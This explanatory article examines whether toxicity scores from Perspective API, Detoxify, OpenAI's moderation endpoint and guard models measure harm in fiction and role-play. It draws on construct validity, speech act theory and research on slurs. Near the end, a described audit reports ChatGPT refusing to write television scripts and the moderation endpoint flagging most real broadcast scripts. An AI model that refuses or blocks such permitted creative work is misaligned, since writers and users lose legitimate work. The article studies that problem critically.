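# Do toxicity scores measure harm in fiction and role-play?

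## Toxicity scores and the question of construct validity

A toxicity score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise objectionable a text appears. It is produced by a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The best-known source of such scores is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017 to help newspapers and platforms moderate reader comments. In a comment section, one real person writes to or about another. Developers and researchers have since run the same kind of classifier over stories, scripts and the output of chatbots that play characters, where the speaker or the target of an insult may be fictional.

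What a toxicity score measures determines whether a high score on fiction or role-play shows that somebody could get hurt, and whether a low score shows that nobody could. Social scientists call this a question of construct validity, which is how far evidence and theory support reading a number as a measure of what its makers meant it to measure.

### From comment to score to flag

Jigsaw's raters read comments and give each one of four labels, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) lists as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by the makers of another classifier, a "Toxic" comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Raters are therefore reporting their own reactions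 as potential participants in the conversation. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw showed each comment in one public release to 3 to 10 people, so that others could train models to predict the probability that an individual finds a comment toxic.

Training then fits the classifier to the labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that outputs a single value between 0 and 1 and learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For one comment with label y (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and score s, the loss is

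L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

The average of L over many similar comments is smallest when s equals the share of them labelled "toxic". Ideally, then, a score of 0.7 is a forecast that about seven in ten raters would object to a comment of this sort. The forecast is less reliable when the new text differs from the training text. Lees and colleagues first trained the model on general web text and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, typically from online forums. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records from Perspective's own traffic, most of them in English.

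Finally, a threshold turns the score into a flag. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation of a commenting system for news sites, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version is still above the threshold, it is held for a moderator to accept or reject. Researchers have often skipped human review and counted every text above some cut-off, commonly 0.7, as toxic.

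### What each instrument takes as input

Perspective scores short texts for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the toxicity score as based on the "perceived impact the text may have in a conversation". Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, makes a weaker claim, that the score reflects a text's similarity to comments that people have called toxic. This second description is closer to what the training procedure does.

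Detoxify is an open-source alternative from the content-moderation company Unitary. It consists of three models, one for each of three public competitions that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020, trained on comments from Wikipedia and the commenting service Civil Comments. Its only input is a string of text. In the model card for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary warns that swearing or insulting words will probably produce a toxic classification "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". In Scientific American, Detoxify's makers gave the example of "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which insults an essay rather than a person. The sentence scores 99.7 percent with the word "stupid" and 0.05 percent without it.

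OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a moderation classifier, which labels text by policy category instead of giving one general score. It also accepts images, and developers can use it to check both a chatbot's input and its output. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, each with a yes-or-no flag and a score. The labels behind the endpoint differ in kind from Jigsaw's. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier version used detailed category definitions and regular calibration sessions so that annotators would apply one written policy and rely less on their own reactions.

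That policy did allow for some context. Markov and colleagues excluded neutral depictions of violence in context, and hateful remarks quoted for commentary, from the content they wanted to catch. They also conceded that "I will kill you", which their scheme labels as violence, might be unobjectionable in fiction. The current description of the violence category is broader, covering any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Under that description, a perfectly accurate classifier would flag the murder in a detective novel. OpenAI's developer guide shows sample output for a single frame of a war film, with a violence score above 0.8. The score correctly detects depicted violence, but it doesn't measure whether the film harmed anyone watching it. The guide advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block.

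Guard models are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) uses a list of risk categories included in its input, so a developer can change the list without retraining the model. Later systems are more flexible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models that interpret a developer's written policy when they classify content, and *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model whose built-in rules an operator can narrow, widen or replace. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of plain-language rules and the record of an interaction, then outputs a written analysis followed by the identifiers of any violated rules.

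For fiction, an operator could in principle give a guard model the whole scene and a rule that exempts insults between characters. Perspective and Detoxify accept neither. The guard model might not apply such a rule well, however. The four-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* judged 89.30 percent of cases correctly on one benchmark and 71.82 percent on another, so following a newly written policy is still error-prone.

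### Perspective's definition and its faults

Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Much of the research on harmful language rests on this definition, often without quoting it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers, 50 to measure online discourse, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to grade language models' output. The remaining 18 were critiques. In some of the 241 papers, researchers asked about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models but reported the toxicity score without mentioning that it was a proxy.

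One weakness of the definition is that it ties toxicity to a single effect on readers. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Apparently such posts keep some readers engaged and drive others away.

Most of the faults lie in how Jigsaw implemented the definition. Perspective scores text without information about who is speaking, who the target is or what came before, so the same words get the same score in a reply to a stranger and in a line of stage dialogue.

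The labels may also diverge from the definition. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme let raters apply the label on either ground alone. If so, a rude remark that nobody would leave over still counts as toxic. But the label wording that Detoxify's makers quote includes both conditions, and Jigsaw left much of the annotation process undocumented, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far the labels diverged from the definition in practice.

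A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches a real frequency, so that about eighty percent of texts scoring 0.8 are toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a data set that was half toxic, a proportion found in almost no real collection of text. If a score of 0.8 is right for that even split, the odds that the text is toxic are four to one. In a collection where one text in twenty is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × (0.05/0.95), or a probability of roughly 17 percent. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the company's own classifier instead produces scores calibrated to the likelihood that content matches a category. Those scores are easier to interpret, but they still give the likelihood of a category match, not of harm.

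Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a full log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark, although their outputs were the same.

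Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any text it received, roughly ninety words of English, and the published documentation didn't mention this limit. Anyone who submitted a chapter of fiction therefore got a score for only its opening paragraph.

These defects are serious, and they affect results. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coding of political incivility, whatever the threshold (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and 1 is perfect). However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own bias tests, so Perspective's failures are unusually well documented, and closed competitors may be no better.

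The Perspective service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw's construct of toxicity will remain in use after the service closes. Detoxify was trained on comments labelled under Jigsaw's scheme, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Perspective scores also serve as labels in RealToxicityPrompts and in training sets for other classifiers, and some language model developers used them to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets so that researchers can still study the tool, and they set out requirements for a successor.

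### Concept, construct and instrument

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. They cannot observe a person's language proficiency directly, only the person's answers on a test. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, trace the term "construct validity" to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who used it for the degree to which test scores reasonably reflect the quality the test is meant to assess. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. Random error averages out over repeated measurements, and a test with little of it is reliable. Systematic error, which pushes scores the same way every time, damages validity. A fixed copy of Detoxify is about as reliable as a test can be because it always gives the same sentence the same score, but this also means it will be wrong about the stupid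 essay on every run.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computing, where systems may measure something convenient in place of the thing that matters. One of their examples comes from American health care, where models that selected patients for extra help used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had worse access to treatment, so the models failed to select many of them. Toxicity could similarly stand in for harm, but this would work only where the two occur together. In fiction, one may often occur without the other.

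Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that separates the levels at which such a substitution can occur. A background concept is the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word such as "harm". Researchers must turn it into an explicit definition, called the construct. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, which for a toxicity score includes the instructions to raters, the trained classifier and the threshold. Separating these levels lets people debate a definition without knowing how to build a classifier. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go directly from the concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to tell what they have measured. They also insist that evidence of an instrument's validity in one setting must be gathered again for another, and novels are a very different setting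 from comment sections.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. Five of these bear most directly on fiction. The examples are hypothetical and assume that the scores are meant to measure harm.

- Content evidence concerns whether the instrument covers every relevant part of the construct and nothing else. A score that jumps at a pirate's oaths and stays flat through a gentle, well-written story that coaches readers in starving themselves fails on both counts.
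- Convergent evidence is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Scores for short stories should rise and fall with the judgements of trained readers who have assessed each whole story for harm.
- Discriminant evidence is the absence of agreement with measures of different things. If war novels outscore romances by a wide margin, and readers find both equally harmless, the score is probably tracking genre.
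- Criterion evidence is a link to some outcome outside the instrument, at the time or later (prediction of a later outcome is predictive validity). Role-play sessions with high scores should more often precede reports of distress from the people who took part.
- Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the scores. A publishing site that hides a survivor's novel about abuse because it crossed a threshold has done damage of its own.

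Jacobs and Wallach's categories also apply to guard models, which are language models acting as judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses these categories to examine such judges. A written policy makes a guard model's construct easier to inspect, but the model's verdicts can match the policy even if the policy doesn't describe harm.

### Measurement invariance between fiction and non-fiction

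The sharpest way to put the problem of fiction is as a condition on error. Let h be the amount of harm a text could do, by some measure independent of the classifier. An instrument has measurement invariance across fiction and non-fiction if

P(flag | harm = h, fiction) = P(flag | harm = h, non-fiction) for every h.

Under this condition, two texts that could do equal harm are equally likely to be flagged, even if only one of them is a story. For raw scores, the condition is that the expected score at each level of harm h should be equal in both groups. Overall flag rates can still differ, because an invariant instrument will flag a smaller share of fiction than of comments if fiction is less harmful on average.

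The equation can fail in two directions. If the left side is larger, the instrument flags fiction more often than equally harmful non-fiction. A high score then overstates the harm in a story, and a filter built on it removes harmless writing. If the left side is smaller, the instrument misses harmful text more often when it is written as fiction, and a low score is weak evidence that a story is harmless. One instrument can fail in both directions at different values of h. A classifier whose scores depend heavily on vocabulary might flag a harmless tavern brawl and pass a politely worded scene in which a character talks a lonely user into self-harm.

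When harm is a yes-or-no label, the condition is the same as what Jacobs and Wallach discuss as error-rate balance, or equalized odds. They describe a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating carried the same probability of reoffending for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Several researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot have both properties when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

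Fiction raises the same difficulty. Suppose an invariant classifier flags 80 percent of harmful texts and 10 percent of harmless ones, in both stories and comments. Suppose also that 20 percent of comments are harmful but only 1 percent of stories are (all these figures are made up). The classifier would then flag 16 percent of comments correctly and 8 percent mistakenly, so two-thirds of its flags on comments would be right. It would flag 0.8 percent of stories correctly and 9.9 percent mistakenly, so only about one in thirteen of its flags on stories would be right. A moderator who assumed that flagged stories were harmful, as they might with flagged comments, would be wrong most of the time, even though the classifier treats equally harmful texts equally.

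Developers can reduce differences between groups in a classifier's scores once they look for them. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples, some pairing insults with people and others pairing them with objects such as a "black blanket". Accuracy on hateful content, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. A similar fix for fiction would need pairs of stories and non-fiction texts that are equally harmful.

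Any test of invariance needs a value of h that is independent of toxicity classifiers, and most evidence on fiction lacks one. That value has to come from readers who know that they are reading fiction, from the people who took part in a role-play, or from what happened to them afterwards. A high flag rate on television scripts, for instance, cannot by itself show that the equation fails, because the rate depends on both the classifier's behaviour and whatever harm the scripts could do. A second toxicity classifier cannot supply h, because two classifiers trained on similar labels can agree and still share the same error.

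## Does the definition of toxicity fit fictional speech?

Perspective API defines toxicity by rudeness and the likelihood that someone will leave the discussion. These criteria suit comment sections, where the person who types an insult usually means it and the people who might leave are reading the same thread. In a novel, the author types the insult, one character says it to another, and the reader is not part of the conversation. It helps to ask whose conduct a toxicity score on such a line could describe before asking whether the score is accurate.

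### Fiction as pretended assertion

The philosopher John Searle gave an influential account of what novelists do. He held that speaking means performing acts such as stating, asking, promising or thanking, which philosophers call illocutionary acts. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compared a newspaper report with the opening of a novel. A reporter who writes that officials rejected a plan by President Nixon is making an assertion, which is subject to four rules. The reporter vouches for the truth of the statement, must be able to back it up, must be telling readers something not already obvious, and must believe it.

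Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green* opens with a second lieutenant pottering in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. None of the four rules applies to Murdoch. The officer need not have existed, and nobody would call her a liar or ask her for evidence.

According to Searle, Murdoch pretends to make assertions, with no intent to deceive. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but a convention shared by writer and reader suspends the commitments that normally go with them. The pretence still involves a real act. A novelist pretends to assert things by really writing sentences, just as a person can pretend to hit a friend by really swinging an arm. Conan Doyle goes further and pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions. An actor pretends to be the character and to perform the character's speech acts, and the script works like a recipe for the pretence. Searle concentrates on assertion,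 but the account extends easily to insults and threats. An actor who shouts "I will kill you" on stage says the words of a threat without threatening anyone.

Searle concludes that the author's intention makes a text fiction, not its wording or meaning, because the sentences in a novel are indistinguishable from those in serious speech. Perspective and Detoxify receive only the text, not the intention behind it. A classifier could still learn to guess that a text is fiction from good clues such as scene headings and "Once upon a time", but these are easy to fake, since anyone can type "Chapter One" above a sincere threat.

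Not everything in a novel is pretence. The name "Napoleon" in *War and Peace* refers to the real Napoleon. Searle tests what an author has committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle makes a mistake if Holmes takes an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington, but not if Watson never lived. Some sentences in novels are plain assertions, such as Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*. Even a story made entirely of pretended assertions can convey a serious message, though Searle admits that there is no general theory of how this works.

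*Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends an older alternative to the pretence account, on which writing fiction is its own kind of speech act, on a par with assertion. Searle objected that the act a sentence performs depends on what it means, so if novelists performed a special act, their words would need special meanings, and readers would have to learn a second set of meanings for the whole language. The dispute matters less for toxicity than it may seem, because on both accounts a novelist who writes an insult for a villain has not thereby insulted anyone.

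Searle's account is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires an intention to pretend, and whether a language model intends anything is an open question. The simplest solution is to look for the intention in the user who asks for a scene or the developer who writes a character's instructions, which resemble Searle's recipe. But a user and a developer may disagree about whether a given reply is still part of the pretense, and a user may stop treating the exchange as pretense halfway through.

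### Using a word and mentioning it

Fictional speech is easy to confuse with quotation, but philosophers treat the two separately. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Similarly, someone who quotes a hateful claim to rebut it is mentioning the claim.

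Classifiers have been poor at distinguishing the use of hateful language from its mention. Gligorić and colleagues tested them on hateful statements paired with expert-written replies that repeated some of the same language. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20 percent of the replies as hateful and missed about 37 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4, now an old model, wrongly marked about 9 percent of the replies. Across this test and a similar one on misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly marked 15.8 percent of replies when it had also mistaken mention for use, and 4.5 percent when it had not. Teaching the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors.

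However, confusing use with mention does not explain every high score on a well-meant reply. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) describes a check on replies that opposed hate speech but had scored as surprisingly toxic. The researchers deleted all block quotations and replaced common slurs with "person", but the scores barely changed, which suggests that many of the replies were simply rude.

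Dialogue in fiction doesn't seem to be a kind of mention, so a classifier that recognizes quotation may still misjudge novels. A villain's speech seldom comes with a disclaimer, whereas a person who rebuts a hateful claim normally disowns it. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger adds, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, that slurs in plays and films keep their emotional force, and that audiences accept them because of it. If the artist were only mentioning the word, as a dictionary does, the scene would lose that force. So the character uses the slur, which leaves open why the audience often doesn't hold that against the artist.

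### Author, character and reader

Speech act theory also distinguishes the words a speaker says (the locution), the act performed in saying them (the illocution) and the effects on an audience (the perlocution). *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) applies this scheme to the output of language models to distinguish what a system does from the impact it has. Perspective combines all three. Its classifier takes words as input, while its definition of toxicity describes both an act ("rude", "disrespectful") and an effect ("likely to make someone leave").

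The three normally go together in a comment section, which is why the definition works as well as it does there, but in a novel they are separated. A villain's insult is fully rude within the story, because the villain means it and the hero may storm out of the room. But the hero isn't in any discussion that a moderator could protect. The author really wrote the words and chose to publish them, but only pretended to insult someone. Authors can also be disrespectful in earnest, for example by writing every member of some nationality as a thief, and that disrespect may not show up in any single line. Cruelty can drive readers away, but putting down a book isn't leaving a discussion, and many people read thrillers for the cruelty.

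So for most fiction, no single level satisfies both halves of the definition. Role-play with a chatbot comes closer to a comment thread, because the user is reader, co-author and often the "you" whom the dialogue addresses. If the chatbot's villain abuses the user's character, the rudeness is fictional, but the user can really leave the conversation. The user may also have asked for the abuse.

### One insult, four targets, two kinds of speaker

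The speaker of the sentence "You are vermin, and nobody would miss you" may be sincere or in character, and "you" may be one person or many. The table shows who could get hurt in each case. The marsh-folk are a fantasy people whose customs and alleged vices closely resemble those that bigots attribute to a real minority.

| Target | Sincere speaker | In-character speaker | Wording in the third person |
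|---|---|---|---|
| A real person | The target, through fear or humiliation, and bystanders who may fear the same treatment | The target, if the story names or plainly depicts them, or a chatbot user who takes the line personally | "My neighbour is vermin…" |
| A real group | Members of the group, directly and through people who adopt the attitude | Members of the group in the audience, and others if the work invites contempt for them | "Immigrants are vermin…" |
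| An imaginary person | Not the target, though other fans in an online discussion may feel attacked and leave | Not the target, though the line may distress a reader who has heard such words in earnest | "The innkeeper is vermin…" |
| An invented group that stands in for a real one | The real group, if listeners know the code | The real group, if readers recognise the likeness and the work invites them to share the contempt | "Marsh-folk are vermin…" |

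In the second person, the wording is identical in all eight cells, so a classifier that receives only the sentence must give them all the same score. In the third person, the subject of the sentence changes from row to row, but the sincere and in-character versions within each row are still identical.

The scores can differ between rows, but not necessarily in line with the harm. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective to score text from a language model. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all outputs and 4.1 percent of those scoring above 0.5. Names of real groups can therefore get high scores partly because they often occur in abusive comments. "Marsh-folk" has no such association, so a bigot's comment that uses it as a code word might score lower than a novelist's scene about immigrants.

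The definition can also fit text about a target that cannot suffer, such as the imaginary innkeeper. If a fan writes on a forum that the innkeeper is vermin, and so is anyone who likes him, the comment is rude and may well make someone leave. The harm falls on someone other than the innkeeper, but this is still the kind of comment Perspective was built to detect.

### The case that harmful language stays harmful

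One response to the table is that the frame makes no moral difference because harmful language is harmful wherever it appears. The best evidence for this concerns slurs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes a property called nondisplaceability. If Sue calls Steve an offensive name and someone reports that "Sue said that that so-and-so Steve is on time", the reporter seems to join in the abuse. The encyclopedia exempts direct quotation, but some philosophers don't. Stojnic and Lepore (2026) point out that even producing a slur, without applying it to anyone, is often taboo.

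*The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument* (Zeman, 2025) surveys experiments that support the stricter view. People rate a slur inside quotation marks as less derogatory than a plain use but still offensive. In other studies, printed slurs shown alone, with no sentence or speaker, primed harmful associations in people outside the target group. If a slur can have this effect on its own, putting it in fiction is unlikely to prevent it.

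Zeman also reconstructs an argument by the philosophers Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro that doesn't depend on anyone taking offence. Slurs do harm partly by normalising contempt for a group. Speakers who know their audience well can sometimes utter a slur without insulting anybody, as when parents tell their son which word he must never repeat. But the parents can't control what he later does with the word they have taught him. Progressive friends who jokingly imitate bigots run a similar risk, because repetition makes the word feel less forbidden. Every use therefore has some potential to cause harm. Zeman leaves fiction aside, but the argument seems to apply with more force to a bestselling novel than to a conversation at home, since the novelist knows almost nothing about the audience.

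Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it safely among themselves. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model can't do the same because it has no identity, so it isn't safe for generated text to include reclaimed terms. They made this argument to defend their instructions to human raters, which did not ask raters to consider a speaker's dialect or race.

Finally, fiction without slurs can still do damage through the serious messages Searle describes. A novel in which every marsh-dweller is a thief can teach readers contempt for the real people the marsh-dwellers resemble, even though no sentence in it asserts anything about those people. Philosophers sometimes call this exporting an attitude from the story to the world.

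These arguments do not fully support their conclusion. The experiments concern slurs, but toxicity scores also respond to swearing, threats and ordinary insults. Calling an innkeeper "vermin", for example, does not demean a group. The same studies found that slurs are less offensive when quoted, so framing affects at least how much they offend. *Inflammatory Language*, a work on slurs, uses "mudblood", the Harry Potter books' insult for wizards born to non-wizard parents, as a placeholder for real slurs. This would be pointless if an invented slur did as much harm as a real one.

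The normalisation argument shows a potential for harm but gives no estimate of its size. Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro conclude that the speaker must weigh the moral drawback of each use of a slur against its benefits, not that such uses should be banned. Zeman notes that this is hard when nobody can foresee all the consequences, and that the argument may show that no context is ever really under control. None of this would justify treating a slur in a novel as equivalent to abuse from a stranger.

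The identity argument is sound for the text Welbl and colleagues studied, which was short continuations of web sentences with no stated speaker. A reader who meets a reclaimed slur there cannot tell who is using it. A playwright or novelist supplies a speaker, who may belong to a community the writer does not. The character's membership helps determine what the word means in the scene, though the writer is still responsible for choosing it. Welbl and colleagues concede that their approach would be wrong for some applications, and writing dialogue is plausibly one of them. The argument still partly applies to a chatbot that moves in and out of character, since a user may not be able to tell who is speaking.

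### Whether the frame removes the harm or changes it

Fictional speech can still cause harm. The opposite view, that the frame removes the harm, is right that an actor who recites a threat threatens nobody and that the innkeeper cannot bleed. But it wrongly infers that the speech has no effects. The conventions Searle describes suspend the speaker's commitments, but the words still affect the audience and can still refer to real people and things. A satirical sketch that gives a private citizen's name and address may contain no sincere assertion and still bring a mob to that person's door. The opposite view would also excuse anyone who added "he said" to a threat.

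A fictional frame arguably changes which harms are possible. One character's insult to another can distress a reader, but it cannot frighten its target, who is imaginary. When a character uses a slur against a real group, the slur does not by itself express the author's contempt, but it can hurt people in the audience or make the word more familiar.

Bolinger offers the most developed version of this position for slurs. When a speaker picks a slur although a neutral word is available, the choice signals that the speaker shares the attitudes associated with it. If the situation forces the choice, as in a direct quotation, the signal disappears. Bolinger treats art as a special kind of forced choice. Audiences should accept a slur in a performance if the work needs it and its purpose justifies it. When either condition fails, they blame the person who decided to include the word, often the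 writer or director rather than the actor.

Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained* and the baseball film *42* both have Black protagonists and repeat the same racial slur, but viewers reacted to them differently. By Bolinger's count, *Django Unchained* uses the slur 110 times, and many viewers found this flippant and excessive. The film *42* uses it 46 times, 30 of them in a single scene that re-enacts the heckling of Jackie Robinson. It drew little complaint and received a PG-13 rating, because softening the scene would have belittled what Robinson endured. A toxicity classifier applied to the heckling scene would receive the 30 slurs but no information about why they were there.

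The comparison is only suggestive. Bolinger acknowledges that the films also differ in tone, style and historical approach, and that Tarantino already had a reputation for using the word. *Django Unchained* also has more than twice as many slurs, so the number alone could explain the reaction. And Bolinger's theory explains when people have reason to take offence, not when they suffer harm, and a scene that an audience accepts can still hurt some of the people watching it.

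Still, this position fits the table better than the alternatives. It recognises that the same words can endanger a neighbour, demean a minority or merely annoy a reader, and it includes the target and the purpose of the work in the judgement. The drawback is that nobody can determine these from a sentence alone.

### Invented groups and the criteria for hate speech

Some definitions already include a target. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) propose five components for building a task-specific definition: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, who is speaking, how the text refers to the group, and what consequences it could have. Researchers can tighten, loosen or leave open most of these, but the text must always refer to the target's group through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock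 you up!" is therefore abusive but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. It becomes hate speech if the speaker adds a slur for that minority.

This definition excludes both the insult to the innkeeper and the insult to a real neighbour, because neither has anything to do with a group. The insult to the neighbour could still do serious harm. A hate-speech definition covers only part of what could hurt people, so a text that falls outside it may still be harmful.

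Khurana and colleagues wrote the criteria with social media and the law in mind, so applying them to invented groups takes more interpretation. One of their worked examples is a list of questions for annotators that follows Dutch law. Suppose an annotator applies this list to "Marsh-folk are vermin", assuming for now that the marsh-folk resemble no real people.

The annotator first checks whether the target is a group defined by race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability. If the task lists actual populations, such as Muslims or immigrants, the marsh-folk don't qualify. If it lists only characteristics, they might pass as a race. The annotator then looks for an explicit reference to the group and finds one, because the sentence names it. Finally, the annotator checks whether the text incites violence, hatred or discrimination, or insults the group. The sentence doesn't meet the incitement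 criterion, because nobody can attack or discriminate against marsh-folk. A literal-minded annotator could still tick "group insult" and label the sentence hate speech. To prevent this, the definition would need to require a real target.

Toxicity instructions usually don't require the target to be real. Welbl and colleagues told their raters that a sentence calling "Aberwakans" poor and stupid was toxic, and the Aberwakans appear to be imaginary. The sentence works as an example of rude wording, but it would be a poor example of harm unless readers took the Aberwakans to represent someone real.

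If the marsh-folk do resemble a real minority, a stereotype is enough to establish the reference, even if the story never names that minority. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a tweet whose writer wonders whether the drivers in a train accident had certain stereotypical names, then adds a hashtag about refugees. The tweet contains no slur, but the names connect it to a group. A story can make the same connection by giving its invented people the vices that bigots ascribe to a real one. Whether it could incite hatred then depends on the rest of the story, including whether readers come to share the contempt or recoil from it.

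Fiction also complicates the question of which group is dominant. Khurana and colleagues define a dominant group by its position in the society where people will use the classifier, so the relevant society is the reader's rather than the story's. An author can make the marsh-folk cruel overlords while the real minority they resemble has almost no power. An annotator who judged by the story's politics would treat the marsh-folk as dominant and, under some versions of the criteria, would excuse the insult for that reason.

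The criteria can also include who is speaking, and Khurana and colleagues mention that artists may deserve more freedom. They reviewed the definitions behind 20 English hate-speech datasets and found none that took the speaker's characteristics into account. In their Dutch example, the annotator records at the end whether an artist or politician was speaking in the course of their work. Answering yes doesn't cancel the label, because a text with an artistic context can still be hate speech.

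## Audits of moderation systems on published fiction

Researchers use algorithm audits to measure how often a working moderation system misjudges fiction. Definitions alone can only show that a toxicity score might do so. In an audit, researchers send many inputs to a closed system and study the outputs. Here the inputs are stories that large audiences have already accepted.

### Broadcast ratings as an outside criterion

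A high flag rate on published fiction is weak evidence of harm without an independent judgement of each work. Auditors have mostly used age ratings for this. In the United States, TV-PG marks a programme as unsuitable for younger children, TV-14 as unsuitable for children under 14, and TV-MA as meant for mature audiences of about 17 and over. The people who assign these ratings know they are judging fiction and can consider the whole programme, including who says a line, to whom and with what result.

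Age ratings can help identify a classifier's false alarms, but they are little help in finding harmful text that it misses. OpenAI requires ChatGPT's users to be at least 13, so if its classifier flags a TV-PG comedy, the flag is hard to justify as protection for those users. But a TV-MA rating doesn't mean that a programme harms the adults who watch it.

Age ratings are a rough criterion even for false alarms, because each rating records suitability for an age group by one country's standards. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) collected ratings from ten national systems for each of 1,012 films. They kept the ten scales separate because the systems apply different standards and their labels aren't interchangeable. Rating bodies also look for much the same things as moderation classifiers, including violence, sex and strong language, so agreement between ratings and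 flags may only mean that both respond to the same content.

### The television-script audit

The main audit of this kind is *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024). The team first wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write television as well as professionals, but it often refused to produce a script. Scheffler (2024), writing for the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, describes one attempt in which a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode produced only a red warning. The team then audited OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the classifier that checked ChatGPT's inputs and outputs.

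The audit covered all 1,392 first-season episodes of the shows on a 2019 list of the 100 most-watched in the United States. The researchers gathered 3,309 synopses: a sentence or two for every episode, a Wikipedia summary for all but three, and a long, often scene-by-scene account for 528. They also found real scripts for 81 of the shows on public websites, nearly all of them for pilots, and checked each against a synopsis.

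The team replaced characters' names with labels such as "Character A" and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write long scripts from each synopsis. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts per synopsis and GPT-4 wrote one, for a total of 9,927. The moderation endpoint didn't always give the same text the same score, so the researchers ran each generated script through it 20 times and each real script 60 times. Including those for the prompts, they collected 269,578 outputs from the endpoint.

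The endpoint flagged 69.1 percent of the real scripts (56 of 81), 18.6 percent of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2 percent of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts from TV-PG shows and 71 percent of those from TV-14 shows. Mahomed and colleagues report that the endpoint flagged at least one GPT-3.5 script for 96 percent of shows, which is less striking given that GPT-3.5 wrote an average of 66 scripts per show.

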